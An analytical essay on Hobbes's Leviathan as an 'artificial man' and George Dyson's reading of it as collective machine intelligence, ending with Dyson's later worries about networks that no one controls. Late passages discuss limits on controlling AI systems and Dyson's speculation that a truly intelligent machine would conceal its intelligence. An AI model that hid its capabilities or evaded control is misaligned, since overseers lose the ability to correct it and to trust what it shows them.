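# George Dyson on Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan as an artificial intelligence

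## What Hobbes meant by an artificial man (1651)

George Dyson is an American historian of technology who writes about the origins of digital computing. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), he traces the idea of thinking machines from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) to the mathematician John von Neumann. Dyson begins with Hobbes because Hobbes opens *Leviathan* (1651) by asking whether clockwork engines have a kind of life, and because Dyson regards the state Hobbes then describes as an early artificial intelligence. He quoted Hobbes's question again in a column for Make, *Retrospect — Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (2009).

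*Leviathan* is a work of political philosophy that addresses the problem of civil war. Hobbes wrote it during the English Civil War, while he lived in exile in Paris and taught mathematics to the future Charles II. He traces war to disagreement. People call whatever they want good and whatever they shun evil, and because their wants differ, they dispute and eventually fight. Rules of decent conduct do not prevent this, because nobody can safely keep them while others are free to break them. His remedy is a commonwealth, his word for a state, in which many people agree to obey one authority, called the sovereign, which may be one person or an assembly. He describes this whole arrangement as an "artificial man".

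### The state as an automaton

Hobbes begins the Introduction by calling nature the art by which God made and governs the world. He used "art" for anything that comes from planning or design, so his first sentence removes the usual contrast between natural and artificial things, since animals are also made. Human art imitates God's and can make an artificial animal.

Hobbes defines life as a motion of limbs that begins in some principal part inside the body. A watch has a spring inside it that moves the rest. He poses his conclusion as a question: why not say that all automata have "an artificiall life"? He describes the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. The argument depends on his definition of life, which he does not defend at this point. Someone who thinks a living thing must also grow, or feel, can accept all that Hobbes writes about the watch and still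 deny that it is alive.

Art can go further and imitate a human being. The result is the commonwealth, an artificial man of greater size and strength than the natural one, whom it exists to protect. Hobbes matches the parts one by one:

| In the human body | In the commonwealth |
|---|---|
| Soul | Sovereignty, which gives life and motion to the whole |
| Joints | Magistrates and other officers who judge and enforce |
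| Nerves | Reward and punishment |
| Strength | The wealth of all the members |
| Business | The people's safety |
| Memory | Counsellors, who suggest what it needs to know |
| Reason and will | Equity and laws |
| Health | Concord |
| Sickness | Sedition |
| Death | Civil war |

The agreements that first joined these parts together resemble God's words at the Creation, "Let us make man".

The artificial man's nerves, which are reward and punishment, make up most of its mechanism. They tie every officer and subject to the seat of sovereignty, so that a decision there makes people act, much as a pulled string moves a limb. Counsellors only remember and suggest. Hobbes also points out that human beings are both the material of this body and its builders. Later in the book, he treats a commonwealth's collapse from within as a design fault, for which he blames people as its makers, not as its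 matter.

Hobbes distrusted comparisons, so it is fair to ask how seriously to take this one. In chapter 4 he lists metaphor among the abuses of speech and denies that metaphors can ever be true grounds for reasoning, though he thinks them less dangerous than other unstable words because their instability is obvious. In chapter 2 he mocks the university philosophers for saying that heavy bodies fall because they have an appetite for rest. By his own rule, the table above proves nothing about states. If *Leviathan* contains a proof, it must be in his accounts of reasoning, representation and covenant.

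### Reasoning as reckoning

In Chapter 5, Hobbes defines reason as "nothing but Reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting the consequences of general names that people have agreed on. He models reasoning on bookkeeping, noting that the Romans called accounts of money *rationes* and extended the word to reasoning about everything else.

Names that Hobbes uses as examples can illustrate the procedure. Adding the name "man" to the name "living creature" gives the affirmation that a man is a living creature. Adding a second affirmation, that Peter is a man, gives the conclusion that Peter is a living creature. Subtracting "Peter is a man" from that conclusion leaves the other premise, that a man is a living creature. On this account, the first affirmation is true because the name "living creature" covers everything that the name "man" covers. Truth and falsehood exist only in speech.

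Hobbes thinks words let people reason about many cases at once. A person without language could set two right angles beside a triangle and work out by thinking that its three angles equal those two, but would have to start again with a triangle of another shape. Someone who has the word "triangle" can see that the result depends only on the straight sides and the three angles, and can record it once for all triangles. Hobbes also sees this method outside geometry, where writers on politics add agreements together to find people's duties, and lawyers add laws to facts to find what is right and wrong in a private person's actions.

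Hobbes does not extend reckoning to machines in these chapters. His automata have life, but as far as he knows, only human beings have speech and, with it, understanding. The only artificial reason in the Introduction is the commonwealth's, which consists of equity and laws that people have made.

Hobbes connects logic to politics through error. Even experts miscount, and an account can be wrong even when many people have approved it. When two people disagree over a sum, there is no natural judge to settle it. They must choose an arbitrator and accept that person's reason as right reason, fight, or leave the matter undecided. Hobbes thinks the same of every other kind of dispute. An arbitrator can end a quarrel without reckoning better than the parties do, and ending quarrels is also the main thing Hobbes wants from a sovereign.

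### How a crowd becomes one person

In chapter 16, Hobbes defines a person as anyone whose words or actions count either as their own or as representing someone else's. He calls the first a natural person and the second an artificial one. He takes the word from the theatre, where the Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask, and he keeps the theatre's vocabulary. The actor speaks and acts for an author, who owns the words and deeds, and authority is the right to act that the author gives. If an attorney signs an agreement for a client, it binds the client as though the client had signed it, but only within the limits of the attorney's commission.

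Even an inanimate thing can be represented in this sense. A church, a hospital or a bridge can have a rector, master or overseer who acts in its name. Since such things cannot authorise anybody, the authority has to come from their owners or governors, and Hobbes concludes that such persons can exist only where there is already a state to uphold them. Pagan gods held property on the same terms. Although Hobbes calls an idol "nothing", state-appointed officers could own land on its behalf.

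Unlike a bridge, a crowd has members who can consent. It becomes one person when one man or one assembly represents it with each member's separate agreement. Hobbes attributes its unity to "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented". The members remain many authors, each of whom owns everything the representative does within the authority given.

If the representative is an assembly, it needs a way to reach a single decision. Hobbes lets the majority speak for all, reasoning that opposing votes cancel out and the surplus votes decide. An assembly with an even number of members may tie and be unable to decide. If each member can veto all the others, Hobbes denies that the group is a representative at all, because it will so often be unable to act, especially in war.

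### The covenant and the mortal god

In chapter 17, Hobbes explains why people would set up such a representative over themselves. Numbers alone do not protect them, because in a large crowd where everyone follows their own judgement, people get in each other's way, and a small group that agrees can beat them. A crowd that unites for a single war will split when the war is over.

Hobbes then considers the objection that bees and ants live together peaceably without government, each following its own judgement and appetite, so people should be able to do the same. This objection matters a good deal for any theory of group intelligence. He gives six answers. People compete for honour, and insects do not. Among insects the private good and the common good coincide, whereas people chiefly enjoy what sets them above others. Insects lack reason and so find no fault with how their common business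 is run, while many people think they could run it better. Insects also lack the art of words, which people use to make good look evil and evil look good. They take no offence while they are at ease, which is when people are most troublesome. Finally, insects agree by nature, while people agree by covenant and need a power to enforce it. Hobbes therefore counts reason and speech, the abilities that make reckoning possible, among the reasons that unguided human cooperation fails.

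The covenant is a promise that all the future subjects make to one another. Each authorises the same man or assembly, and gives up to it the right of self-government, on condition that the others do likewise. Hobbes calls the result more than consent, "a reall Unitie of them all". He names it Leviathan or, more reverently, the "Mortall God" to which people owe their peace and defence under the immortal God. Force must back the promise, since "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". The sovereign holds so much of everyone's strength that fear of it directs their wills towards peace at home and mutual aid against enemies abroad. Hobbes allows that conquest can also produce a commonwealth, when the defeated submit in exchange for their lives.

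Hobbes locates the "real unity" in "one and the same Person", and chapter 16 has already explained that a crowd is one person through its representative. This suggests that he does not mean a new being with a mind of its own, though the phrase "real unity" can be read that way. The subjects submit their wills and judgements to the sovereign's. Something like pooling happens only when the sovereign is an assembly, where the members' votes are counted.

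Hobbes concedes that subjects may look miserable, because they are exposed to the passions of whoever holds unlimited power. He replies that the worst any government does to its people in general is scarcely noticeable beside the calamities of civil war, and that rulers gain little by weakening their subjects, whose vigour is the rulers' own strength. This reply is weaker for individuals than for the people as a whole. A chapter later, Hobbes admits that a monarch may strip a subject of everything to enrich a favourite. He calls this a great and inevitable inconvenience, and adds that assemblies do it too.

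### The giant on the title page

The picture at the front of the book illustrates much of this. A crowned giant rises behind a landscape, his torso and arms filled with more than three hundred small human figures. He holds a sword in one hand and a bishop's crosier in the other. The Devon and Exeter Institution's *The frontispiece as a ‘threshold of interpretation’* explains these as signs of earthly and church authority. A Latin verse from the Book of Job appears above his head, which translates as "there is no power on earth to compare with him."

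Historians agree that the French printmaker Abraham Bosse made the image. In *Hobbes and Hats*, Bejan (2023) argues that Hobbes was probably closely involved, since Bosse's workshop was near Hobbes's home in Paris. In the printed version, the little figures turn their backs on the reader and look up at the sovereign's face. In the manuscript that Hobbes gave to the future Charles II, they look outwards, bareheaded and open-mouthed. Bejan reports one explanation for the difference, that the print was drawn for subjects and the manuscript for a would-be sovereign. The print fits chapter 16 well, because the crowd makes up the body and the only face a reader can make out is the representative's.

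Most of the men in the print also keep their hats on, which was disrespectful at best in the presence of a king. Bejan thinks the hats deliberately illustrate representation and the natural equality of subjects. The idea more likely came from Hobbes than from Bosse, because Bosse drew inferiors bareheaded before royalty elsewhere, though he may simply have liked how the hats looked.

Hobbes explains the title at the end of chapter 28. He took it from the last two verses of Job 41, where God describes a creature without fear or equal on earth and calls him king of the proud. Pride is one of the passions that, in Hobbes's account, forced people to submit to government. Hobbes adds that this Leviathan is mortal and liable to decay like every other earthly creature, and he discusses its diseases in the next chapter.

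### Diseases and death

The gravest diseases of Hobbes's artificial man come from weak or divided sovereignty. Hobbes compares a church that claims to make law alongside the state to epilepsy, which he describes as a foreign spirit seizing the nerves and throwing the limbs about. Where one body controls taxes, another commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a third, he sees three factions and three sovereigns. He can find no disease that matches this condition exactly, but he recalls seeing a man with another man growing out of his side, and says the comparison would have been exact if a third had been growing from the other side.

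Hobbes lists corporations further down, among the ailments he ranks as less dangerous. He describes a great number of them as "many lesser Common-wealths in the bowels of a greater", like worms in a man's entrails. He has just complained about towns big enough to raise and pay for an army, so he seems to be worried about rival centres of power inside the state. He lists monopolies separately, saying that they gather the commonwealth's money in a few private hands, as blood collects in the chest and inflames it in pleurisy.

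The artificial man dies when an enemy, foreign or domestic, wins a final victory and the sovereign can no longer protect anyone. Hobbes compares the members to a carcass after the soul has left it. They may then seek protection wherever they can find it, and they owe obedience to whoever provides it.

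## How Dyson read Leviathan as a collective intelligence (1997 to 2009)

Dyson keeps Hobbes's artificial man but drops the sovereign, which it cannot survive without in Hobbes's account. "Leviathan", the opening chapter of Dyson's 1997 book, presents Hobbes as someone who saw that people, with their institutions and machines, could form an intelligence greater than their own.

Dyson's way of choosing writers affects how he reads them. He describes himself as a historian, not a futurist. In a lecture at Wake Forest University, *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2000), he said he looks for people who "predicted the present", because anyone who did so may also have seen a little further. This is a good way to find forgotten writers, but it favours the passages that sound most modern, and much of Hobbes's writing does not sound modern.

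### Reasoning and the group mind

The first of the chapter's two claims about Hobbes is that he turned reasoning into a kind of computation. Dyson quotes the account of reckoning in *Leviathan* and a later work, published in English in 1656, in which Hobbes writes "By ratiocination I mean computation". Hobbes is willing to include multiplication and division, since multiplying is only repeated addition of equal amounts and dividing is only repeated subtraction of them. Dyson compares this with programming, in which people reduce a spreadsheet or a game, one layer at a time, to adding and subtracting numbers.

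Dyson's other claim is that Hobbes described a mind of a higher order than its human members. In a 1997 review of the book for the engineering magazine IEEE Micro, Richard Mateosian summarises Dyson's reasoning that people, institutions and machines produce a group intelligence at a level above their own, just as the parts of a body produce a person who lives and thinks at a level that no heart, nerve or muscle reaches.

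Neither claim implies the other. A pocket calculator computes without being a society, and a beehive may solve problems without any bee calculating the answer. Hobbes's materialism connects the two claims. In the lecture, Dyson quotes Hobbes's objections to the French philosopher René Descartes, who held that thought is separate from the body. Hobbes answered that the mind is "nothing but motions in some parts of an organical body". If so, matter arranged in some other way might also think. Hobbes did not draw that conclusion about the state, which in his account has no faculty of reason except its laws.

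Dyson's 2009 column for Make combines the two claims. Dyson writes that Hobbes believed the commonwealth, through its institutions and machines, "would coalesce" into Leviathan, and that the book suggested an artificial intelligence would fill the gap between God's intelligence and humankind's. Hobbes does place his "Mortall God" between people and the immortal God, but he does so because of its power, and he does not argue that it is more intelligent than its members. The machines are mostly Dyson's addition. As Ziyaad Bhorat points out in a paper on Hobbes and automata, *Leviathan* mentions automata only once, in the Introduction. Hobbes's people also form a commonwealth by making a covenant or submitting to a conqueror, not by coalescing.

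### Did Hobbes predict digital computing?

The Make column also credits Hobbes with having "predicted" the era of digital computation. This is too strong, because Hobbes's reckoning works on names, and he thought only human beings had speech. In the lecture, Dyson goes further and describes Hobbes as building thought out of "binary arithmetic", but the passage he then quotes contains nothing about binary numbers.

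Dyson was more careful later. In a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints, he credits the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz with establishing, in 1679, that zero and one are enough for both logic and arithmetic. He says Leibniz was following Hobbes's lead. Leibniz also proposed a machine that would have computed by running marbles down tracks.

An audience member's notes on a 2005 talk, *George Dyson on Turing's Cathederal (ETech 2005)* (2006), record a bolder claim, that Hobbes invented recursive functions (functions defined in terms of themselves). Dyson may have had in mind another of the objections to Descartes, that one can go on forever asking how we know that we know that we know. That infinite regress is very different from the theory of recursive functions, which mathematicians developed mainly in the twentieth century. Husbands's claim in *Machine Intelligence*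 is easier to defend. He writes that Hobbes helped create the intellectual climate from which the science of machine intelligence eventually came.

Dyson also exaggerates Hobbes's escape from the charge of heresy. In the lecture, he says Hobbes was nearly burned at the stake and the king pardoned him. In Make, he writes that Hobbes avoided a death sentence "only through his friendship with King Charles II". Leviathan did offend people, including Alexander Ross, who accused Hobbes of claiming that a wind, not the Holy Spirit, moved on the waters at the Creation. Charles also protected Hobbes and paid him a pension, but no court ever convicted Hobbes of heresy, so the king had nothing to pardon.

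For the first nine years after *Leviathan* appeared, Charles did not rule England and could not protect anyone there. Hobbes kept a low political profile under Cromwell and lived fairly untroubled, according to Philosophy Now's *Thomas Hobbes*. The serious danger came in 1666, when the House of Commons told a committee working on a bill against atheism to look into *Leviathan*. The bill never became law, and England had not burned anyone for heresy since 1612. Royal favour probably helped Hobbes a good deal, but it was not the only thing that kept him safe.

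### From neurons to a larger mind

Dyson's main argument concerns the present, and it can stand without Hobbes. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A single neuron is not intelligent, but a brain made of connected neurons is.
2. Intelligence therefore comes from the interaction of many simple parts, whatever those parts are.
3. Computers and telecommunications now connect people and machines in a comparable way.
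4. So a larger intelligence, made of people and machines, may be forming.

Dyson's argument depends mostly on the second step. Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* quotes his claim that "all intelligence is collective," which he applies to a billion neurons, a billion microprocessors or the billion molecules of a cell. Even if that is true, it does not follow that every collective is intelligent. A kidney is also a large number of cells working together, but it is not intelligent. Dyson needs some reason to think that the network of people and machines resembles a brain more than a kidney.

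The philosopher Peter Suber, whose *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines* is the most useful assessment of the argument, lists several of the book's examples besides brains and Hobbes's commonwealth: teams of human calculators, free-market economies and the evolution of many-celled organisms. In each, a group solves problems that its members could not solve separately. This is good evidence for collective intelligence but much weaker evidence for a composite mind, because a market can arrive at a price that no trader could have worked out even if nothing understands or wants that price.

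Dyson could reply that this standard is too human. Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, an excerpt from the book, borrows an argument from the mathematician Nils Barricelli, who treated problem-solving as the main element of intelligence. Nobody concludes that a person is unintelligent because each neuron does a job that requires no intelligence. Barricelli thought it equally mistaken to deny that evolution is intelligent because births and deaths require none. Dyson extends the point to machines, whose individual stupidity does not show whether they are intelligent together. This is a fair answer to anyone who argues from mindless parts to a mindless whole, but it does not show that any particular whole has a mind, since the same argument would apply to a whole without one.

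The comparison between neurons and people is also awkward because the first step of the argument depends on parts that have no intelligence, whereas Dyson describes the new organism as "composed of individual intelligences". People, unlike neurons, compete for honour and may think they could govern better than others. Hobbes gave these among his reasons why people cannot live together as bees and ants do, and they apply to people at computers too.

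Dyson openly relied on analogy, which Hobbes would not have accepted as proof. "You can only sort of hint at things," Dyson told Salon, adding that one has to depend heavily on analogies.

### Butler and Barricelli supply the evolution

In Hobbes's account, people create the commonwealth by agreement. Nobody set out to build the internet as a mind, so Dyson needs a process that could produce a mind without a plan. Mateosian thinks Hobbes falls short of a coherent modern position only in lacking such a process.

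Dyson finds it first in Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English novelist who read Darwin's *Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. In 1863 Butler published a letter in a local newspaper under the title that Dyson later borrowed. In the letter, which the blog Rough Type reprints, Butler suggests that usefulness to people has done for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. On this view, people keep and copy the machines that serve them well, and a lineage develops that no single inventor planned. In a passage that Make quotes, Butler answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by asking how few machines have not been systematically produced by other machines.

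Butler later quarrelled with Darwin over the role of chance. The biologist Lynn Margulis explains the dispute in *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), her review of Dyson's book. Butler held that living things direct their own evolution by responding to their surroundings, through "cunning" rather than the luck Darwin relied on. He also held that tools and machines evolve along with the creatures that use them. Margulis agrees with Butler and Dyson, but their view conflicts with standard evolutionary theory, which holds that mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs. Butler's idea of selection by usefulness does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, but it explains only how useful machines spread, not how machines and people could become parts of one thing.

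Dyson draws on symbiogenesis, the origin of more complex organisms through the lasting union of simpler ones. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky named the theory in 1909. A lichen, which is an alga and a fungus living as one, is the standard example. Dyson explains the theory's appeal by comparing it with writing, where it is easier to make a sentence by combining words than by combining letters.

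Barricelli tested the theory in 1953 on von Neumann's computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Dyson grew up. He set up a ring of 512 cells, each either empty or holding an 8-bit number, and chose the starting numbers by drawing cards from a shuffled deck. In each generation, the numbers moved to new cells based on the positions and values of other numbers. A number could reproduce only when different numbers were present. Further rules determined what happened when two numbers landed in the same cell.

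Groups of numbers that reproduced together soon appeared. Some could repair themselves after losing digits, and some exchanged segments, which produced more of the successful new varieties than mutation did. Parasites also appeared. Within a few hundred generations, a single variety had taken over and evolution stopped. Barricelli restarted it by applying different rules in different regions and swapping stretches of numbers between parallel runs, and kept the experiments going for more than 5,000 generations.

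The experiment shows that simple copying rules can produce cooperating groups that nobody specified in advance, but it shows very little about societies. Barricelli built in the need for partners by writing rules under which no number could reproduce alone. Unlike people, his numbers could not refuse to join a group or complain about how others ran it. And when a run got stuck, he changed the rules, which nobody can do for Dyson's network as a whole. Barricelli warned against attributing too many properties of living things to his numbers. He thought it made no sense to ask whether they were alive until someone had defined "living".

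### Many minds or one

In the book, Dyson asks whether human beings will "remain of many minds, or merge into one". He asked his Wake Forest audience the same question in 2000, and also asked whether genetic engineering would split humanity into several species. He did not answer either question, but said that computers "offer that potential".

Dyson first argues from physics that a merger is possible. The lecture's title reverses that of a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued that no law of physics prevents people from building machines atom by atom. Dyson adds that no law prevents living things from becoming very large, either. Bodies and nervous systems have limited their size so far, but signals in optical fibre could coordinate something much bigger than a whale. He concedes that this "gets to be science fiction".

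He also thought that the advantages of merging push life towards larger units, and he gave as an example the internet company AOL and the media company Time Warner, which had announced their merger that month. They separated in 2009, so they turned out to be a poor example of a lasting union.

Barricelli's results also count against a complete merger. His numbers stopped evolving once they were all alike, and Dyson stressed in the same lecture that evolution needs diversity. If the comparison with human minds holds at all, merging completely would end the process that Dyson credits with producing intelligence. He seems to have had a looser union in mind, in which people remain distinct but depend on the whole. Even that could take away much of their freedom. He told Salon that for single-celled organisms, the arrival of many-celled ones was "the end of freedom", and "We're at that stage now."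 He said that whether this was good or bad depended on how one looked at it. Hobbes's subjects also give up their freedom to govern themselves, but unlike cells, they know what they are promising and what they expect in return.

### A whole without a ruler

Dyson and Hobbes differ most deeply on what makes many people one. In *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, Skinner (1999) asks how the state can make laws or declare war if, as Hobbes says, it holds sovereign power but is "but a word, without substance", and cannot do anything. Skinner's answer rests on Hobbes's account of authorised representatives, whose acts count as the state's own. He traces the idea to Roman law, under which a shipowner who appointed a captain could be liable for what the captain did. Hobbes had raised the problem in his earlier political works, but he worked out the part about authority only in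 *Leviathan*.

Scholars disagree about what kind of person this makes the state. Skinner called it a "purely artificial person", comparable to the bridge or hospital that an overseer represents. David Runciman replied in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000) that it is better called a person "by fiction", a view Skinner came to share. Hobbes's remark that bridges and hospitals can have representatives only where a state already exists is a difficulty for both readings, because it cannot explain how the first state got a representative. Another possible reading is that the state is only the relation between a sovereign and the subjects who authorise it. None of these readings requires the state to have thoughts of its own.

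The collective intelligence Dyson describes has no representative, and he does not want it to have one. In the lecture, he quotes Butler's remark of 1887 that the design in nature does not shape us from outside, as a potter shapes clay, but works by "inhering democratically within", and he told his audience that he shared this view. The intelligence lies in the interaction of the parts, and nobody has authorised anything. Hobbes called people in that condition a multitude, and Skinner quotes him as writing in 1642 that no action or right can belong to a multitude that is not united. Dyson expects leaderless interaction to produce a mind, but Hobbes expected something close to it to lead to war.

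Hobbes may be wrong about this. Dyson's history contains a good counterexample in the work of Paul Baran, who designed a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. As Mateosian relates, control in Baran's scheme is distributed across the network, so messages get through without a central authority. This shows that coordination without a ruler is possible, at least among machines that all follow the same rules and have nothing to gain by breaking them. Hobbes was concerned with people who do have something to gain by breaking the rules. The internet's success is a reason to revise Hobbes's view, but it isn't evidence that he believed in leaderless intelligence.

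### Suber's objection

Suber describes the book as "an argument disguised as an intellectual history" and thinks the history is much the better part. Dyson states his thesis mainly in reflections at the ends of chapters. Suber finds these plausible and intriguing, but "always brief, sometimes oracular, and not closely tied to evidence in the chapter". He compares them to the claims in student papers that a colleague of his marks "important if true". Salon's reviewer similarly could not see how routers, telecommunication lines and torrents of data add up to a new intelligent species.

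Suber then partly defends Dyson, suggesting that the thesis may not yet allow the detailed argument philosophers expect, but that Dyson has collected enough evidence to make the thesis plausible and to alert readers to further clues. This is generous, because readers can only look for clues if they know what would count as one, and Dyson makes that difficult. In the lecture, he calls real intelligence a "diffuse, indefinable thing", which need not speak English or work on a human timescale. A network that showed no sign of thinking would fit that description.

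Suber also credits Dyson with ignoring the stand-alone thinking machine of science fiction and describing people and machines as partners that evolve together, which makes machine intelligence closer to an extension of human society than to a rival. But Dyson underestimated the stand-alone machine. He told the Wake Forest students in 2000 that he had "grave doubts" he would live to see one that could sit on a desk and understand jokes, and language models can now explain jokes well. Their success does not refute his thesis about the network, which concerns something larger than any one machine. Suber recommended the book to philosophers partly because he hoped somebody would develop the thesis further.

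## Dyson's later essays on networks that no one controls (2019 onward)

In 1997, Dyson asked whether people and their machines might merge into one mind. By 2019, he was more worried about what such a network would control. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without thinking, and a network could likewise direct what people do whether or not it has a mind. The later claim is easier to test because researchers can look for changes in people's behaviour without settling what counts as thinking.

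Dyson was already moving away from the idea of a single thinking machine in 2015. That year Edge, a website for essays by scientists and other writers, asked its contributors about machines that think. Dyson said in his answer, *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, that no individual deterministic machine, one whose every step follows from the last, would ever think as people do. He called networks of such machines "a different question".

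In *The Third Law* (2019), Dyson writes that "what we should be worried about is the emergence of control". He takes the worry from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener warned in 1949 about control systems beyond human control. His warning seemed not to apply to the first computers, since they did only what programmers told them. Dyson thinks this is no longer reassuring, because the most important systems are now networks whose behaviour nobody programmed.

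Dyson mentions Hobbes once in the essay, listing him with Leibniz among the "Old Testament prophets" of computing, who supplied the logic before Turing, von Neumann and others supplied the machines. He doesn't mention *Leviathan* there, and he doesn't mention Hobbes at all in his two other Edge pieces of 2019. Dyson has kept Hobbes's account of reckoning but left out the artificial man, an odd omission in essays about who is in charge.

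### When a map begins to direct traffic

Dyson borrowed the title of *Childhood's End* (2019) from Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 novel, in which benevolent alien Overlords bring humanity many conveniences. He notes that the story "does not end well." In his account, people once controlled the machines they wrote instructions for, but then codes began copying themselves and machines began instructing other machines. Now, he says, most people follow instructions from computers most of the time.

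Companies brought this about, sometimes by accident, when they built models that took over from the things they modelled. Dyson's examples are the search engine, the traffic map and the social network. *The Third Law* gives an older example. In 1958, the United States built an air-defence system called SAGE, which needed a live map of commercial flights to pick out hostile aircraft. SAGE led to Sabre, the first real-time airline reservation system. Sabre began as a map of which seats were free and, Dyson says, came to control where and when airliners would fly.

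Dyson's strongest claim about these networks is in *Childhood's End*, where he writes that a search engine "is no longer a model of human knowledge, it is human knowledge". This can't be literally true, since people know how to swim and how to calm a baby without a search engine. He makes a better comparison in his book *Analogia* (2020), in a passage that Popova quotes in *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future*. There he says a dictionary doesn't just catalogue a language but defines it over time. It is believable that search engines similarly have a strong influence on what people think, but dictionaries have editors who choose what goes in.

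The traffic map is his clearest case. Drivers get access to the map in exchange for reporting their own speed and location, and the result is "a fully decentralized control system". An invented example can test this. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose each morning between two routes. Route A takes 10 + a/50 minutes, where a is the number of drivers on it, and route B takes 15 + b/50 minutes. If everybody takes A, the journey lasts 30 minutes while B stands empty at 15, so drivers who see the map start moving to B. They stop when neither road is quicker:

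10 + a/50 = 15 + (1,000 − a)/50, which gives a = 625.

Both roads then take 22.5 minutes. Nobody assigned the drivers to their roads, and no driver needs to know the formula. Each driver follows their own judgement, and the roads balance because each extra car makes a road less attractive to the next driver. Hobbes expected people acting on their own judgement to get in one another's way, so this example supports Dyson's view that order can arise without a ruler.

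If the map's owner secretly adds 5 minutes to the time shown for A, drivers move until the displayed times match at 25 minutes each.

| | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Real time on A | Real time on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | 625 | 375 | 22.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes added to A | 500 | 500 | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |

The owner has moved 125 drivers by changing one number. The average journey is still 22.5 minutes, so a city that watched only the average would notice nothing. Drivers on B are worse off, but they would find their road exactly as slow as the map showed. An owner who meant well might add 2.5 minutes instead of 5, which would produce the shortest possible average journey but save only about nine seconds per driver.

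So the example counts against Dyson's conclusion that "No one is at the controls." Nobody directs each car, but somebody sets the terms on which drivers choose. Dyson partly concedes this later in the same essay, writing that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. Edge also implied that a few people rule when it introduced the essay by saying that nations are in decline and a state called "Oligarchia" is on the rise.

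Whether anyone controls the map also matters for Dyson's claim that governments "are being left behind" because they cling to old models and methods of control. If nobody controlled it, a government would have nobody to give orders to. But if a company can add five minutes to a travel time on the map, a government can inspect the company's figures and fine it for false ones. Governments may be too slow or lack the expertise to do this, but they would still have the power to do it.

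### Dyson's three laws

Dyson has a more general argument that control will slip away, which he puts in the form of three laws of artificial intelligence:

1. An effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. He calls this Ashby's law, after the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.
2. A complex system is its own simplest description, so that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism. He credits this to von Neumann.
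3. A system simple enough to understand will not be complicated enough to behave intelligently, and a system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand.

Ashby's law is more exact than Dyson's wording of it. It compares the number of different disturbances that can hit a system with the number of different responses the controller has. Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses, and that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the controller responds to them in the same way. The controller must use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances, so at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes are possible. It would need 12 responses to hold the system to a single outcome.

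The controller here doesn't need to match the system's whole complexity. A thermostat is far simpler than the movement of air in a room, but it only has to respond to whether the room is too cold or too warm. The law does limit fine control, where each kind of disturbance needs its own correction.

Ashby's law doesn't limit a simple stop, because the law assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. A circuit breaker cuts the current whatever caused the surge, so it has to detect only that something is wrong, not which of 12 possible faults occurred. It also cuts power to everything else on the circuit. A stop needs a place to act, and a network that runs on thousands of independently owned machines may have no single switch. That is a serious difficulty, but it comes from who owns and connects the machines, not from Ashby's law.

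Dyson states the third law without arguing for it. It seems to follow from the second if understanding a system means having a complete description that is simpler than the system. People usually mean something more modest by understanding, such as predicting the part they care about. The map's owner in the traffic example understands the drivers well enough to move 125 of them without knowing anything about their lives.

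Dyson's argument is stronger when he describes what he calls the loophole in the third law, which is that people can build something without understanding it. He is answering those who take comfort from the idea that nobody can build a superhuman intelligence before understanding intelligence. His point describes current AI well, since engineers train neural networks by adjusting the strengths of many connections and don't write out the resulting behaviour.

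Dyson concludes from the loophole that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that people's relationship with true AI will rest on faith. This conclusion is hasty, because people rely on medicines and aircraft on the basis of tests and safety margins, which fall well short of proof but are much better than faith.

Dyson emphasized faith more in *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, a discussion that Edge published in August 2019. He retells a mathematician's game-theory argument that if there is a God, the payoff is always higher if God stays hidden. He then proposes that the real test of an intelligent machine is whether it is intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence. This test has the same weakness as his remark in 2000 that real intelligence is indefinable, because a network that gave no sign of a mind would still qualify as intelligent. His claim about control doesn't share this weakness,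 since a network that controls people has to change what they do.

Caroline Jones, another participant, asked Dyson whether he was recommending faith in the goodness of AI. He said no, and that he was more suspicious than Wiener. He summarised Wiener's warning, which rests on the assumption that somebody ends up in control, as "if you hand this over to the corporations, you're in trouble."

### The dispute over analog computing

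Dyson's explanation of why control is slipping away depends on his idea of analog computing. Digital computing uses whole numbers and separate steps, while analog computing uses continuous quantities. Dyson's example is finding the middle of a road. The digital method is to measure the width in some unit and divide by two, which gives an answer to the nearest unit. The analog method needs no units, because one can stretch a piece of string across the road and fold it in half.

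He adds that in analog computing the complexity is in the pattern of connections, not in code. He says a brain works this way because it relies on how often neurons fire, and no single pulse carries a coded instruction. He thinks bits in large networks now work the same way, as flows whose overall rates matter, so that digital parts together form analog computers. "Analog is back, and its nature is to assume control," he writes. His evidence is that nervous systems learn to control their surroundings. But nervous systems evolved in animals that had to find food and avoid being eaten, and the piece of string, which he also counts as an analog computer, has no tendency to control anything.

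Several scientists and engineers objected at the August discussion. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis asked whether Dyson was making too much of the difference between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson replied. In *Emergences*, Hillis calls his own perspective closest to Dyson's, but he thought the difference was only one of engineering. All signals pick up noise. Analog systems usually deal with it by accepting only certain frequencies, and digital systems by accepting only certain signal levels. Either method can represent a quantity as precisely as one likes. In practice digital methods are more precise, although they use a lot of power.

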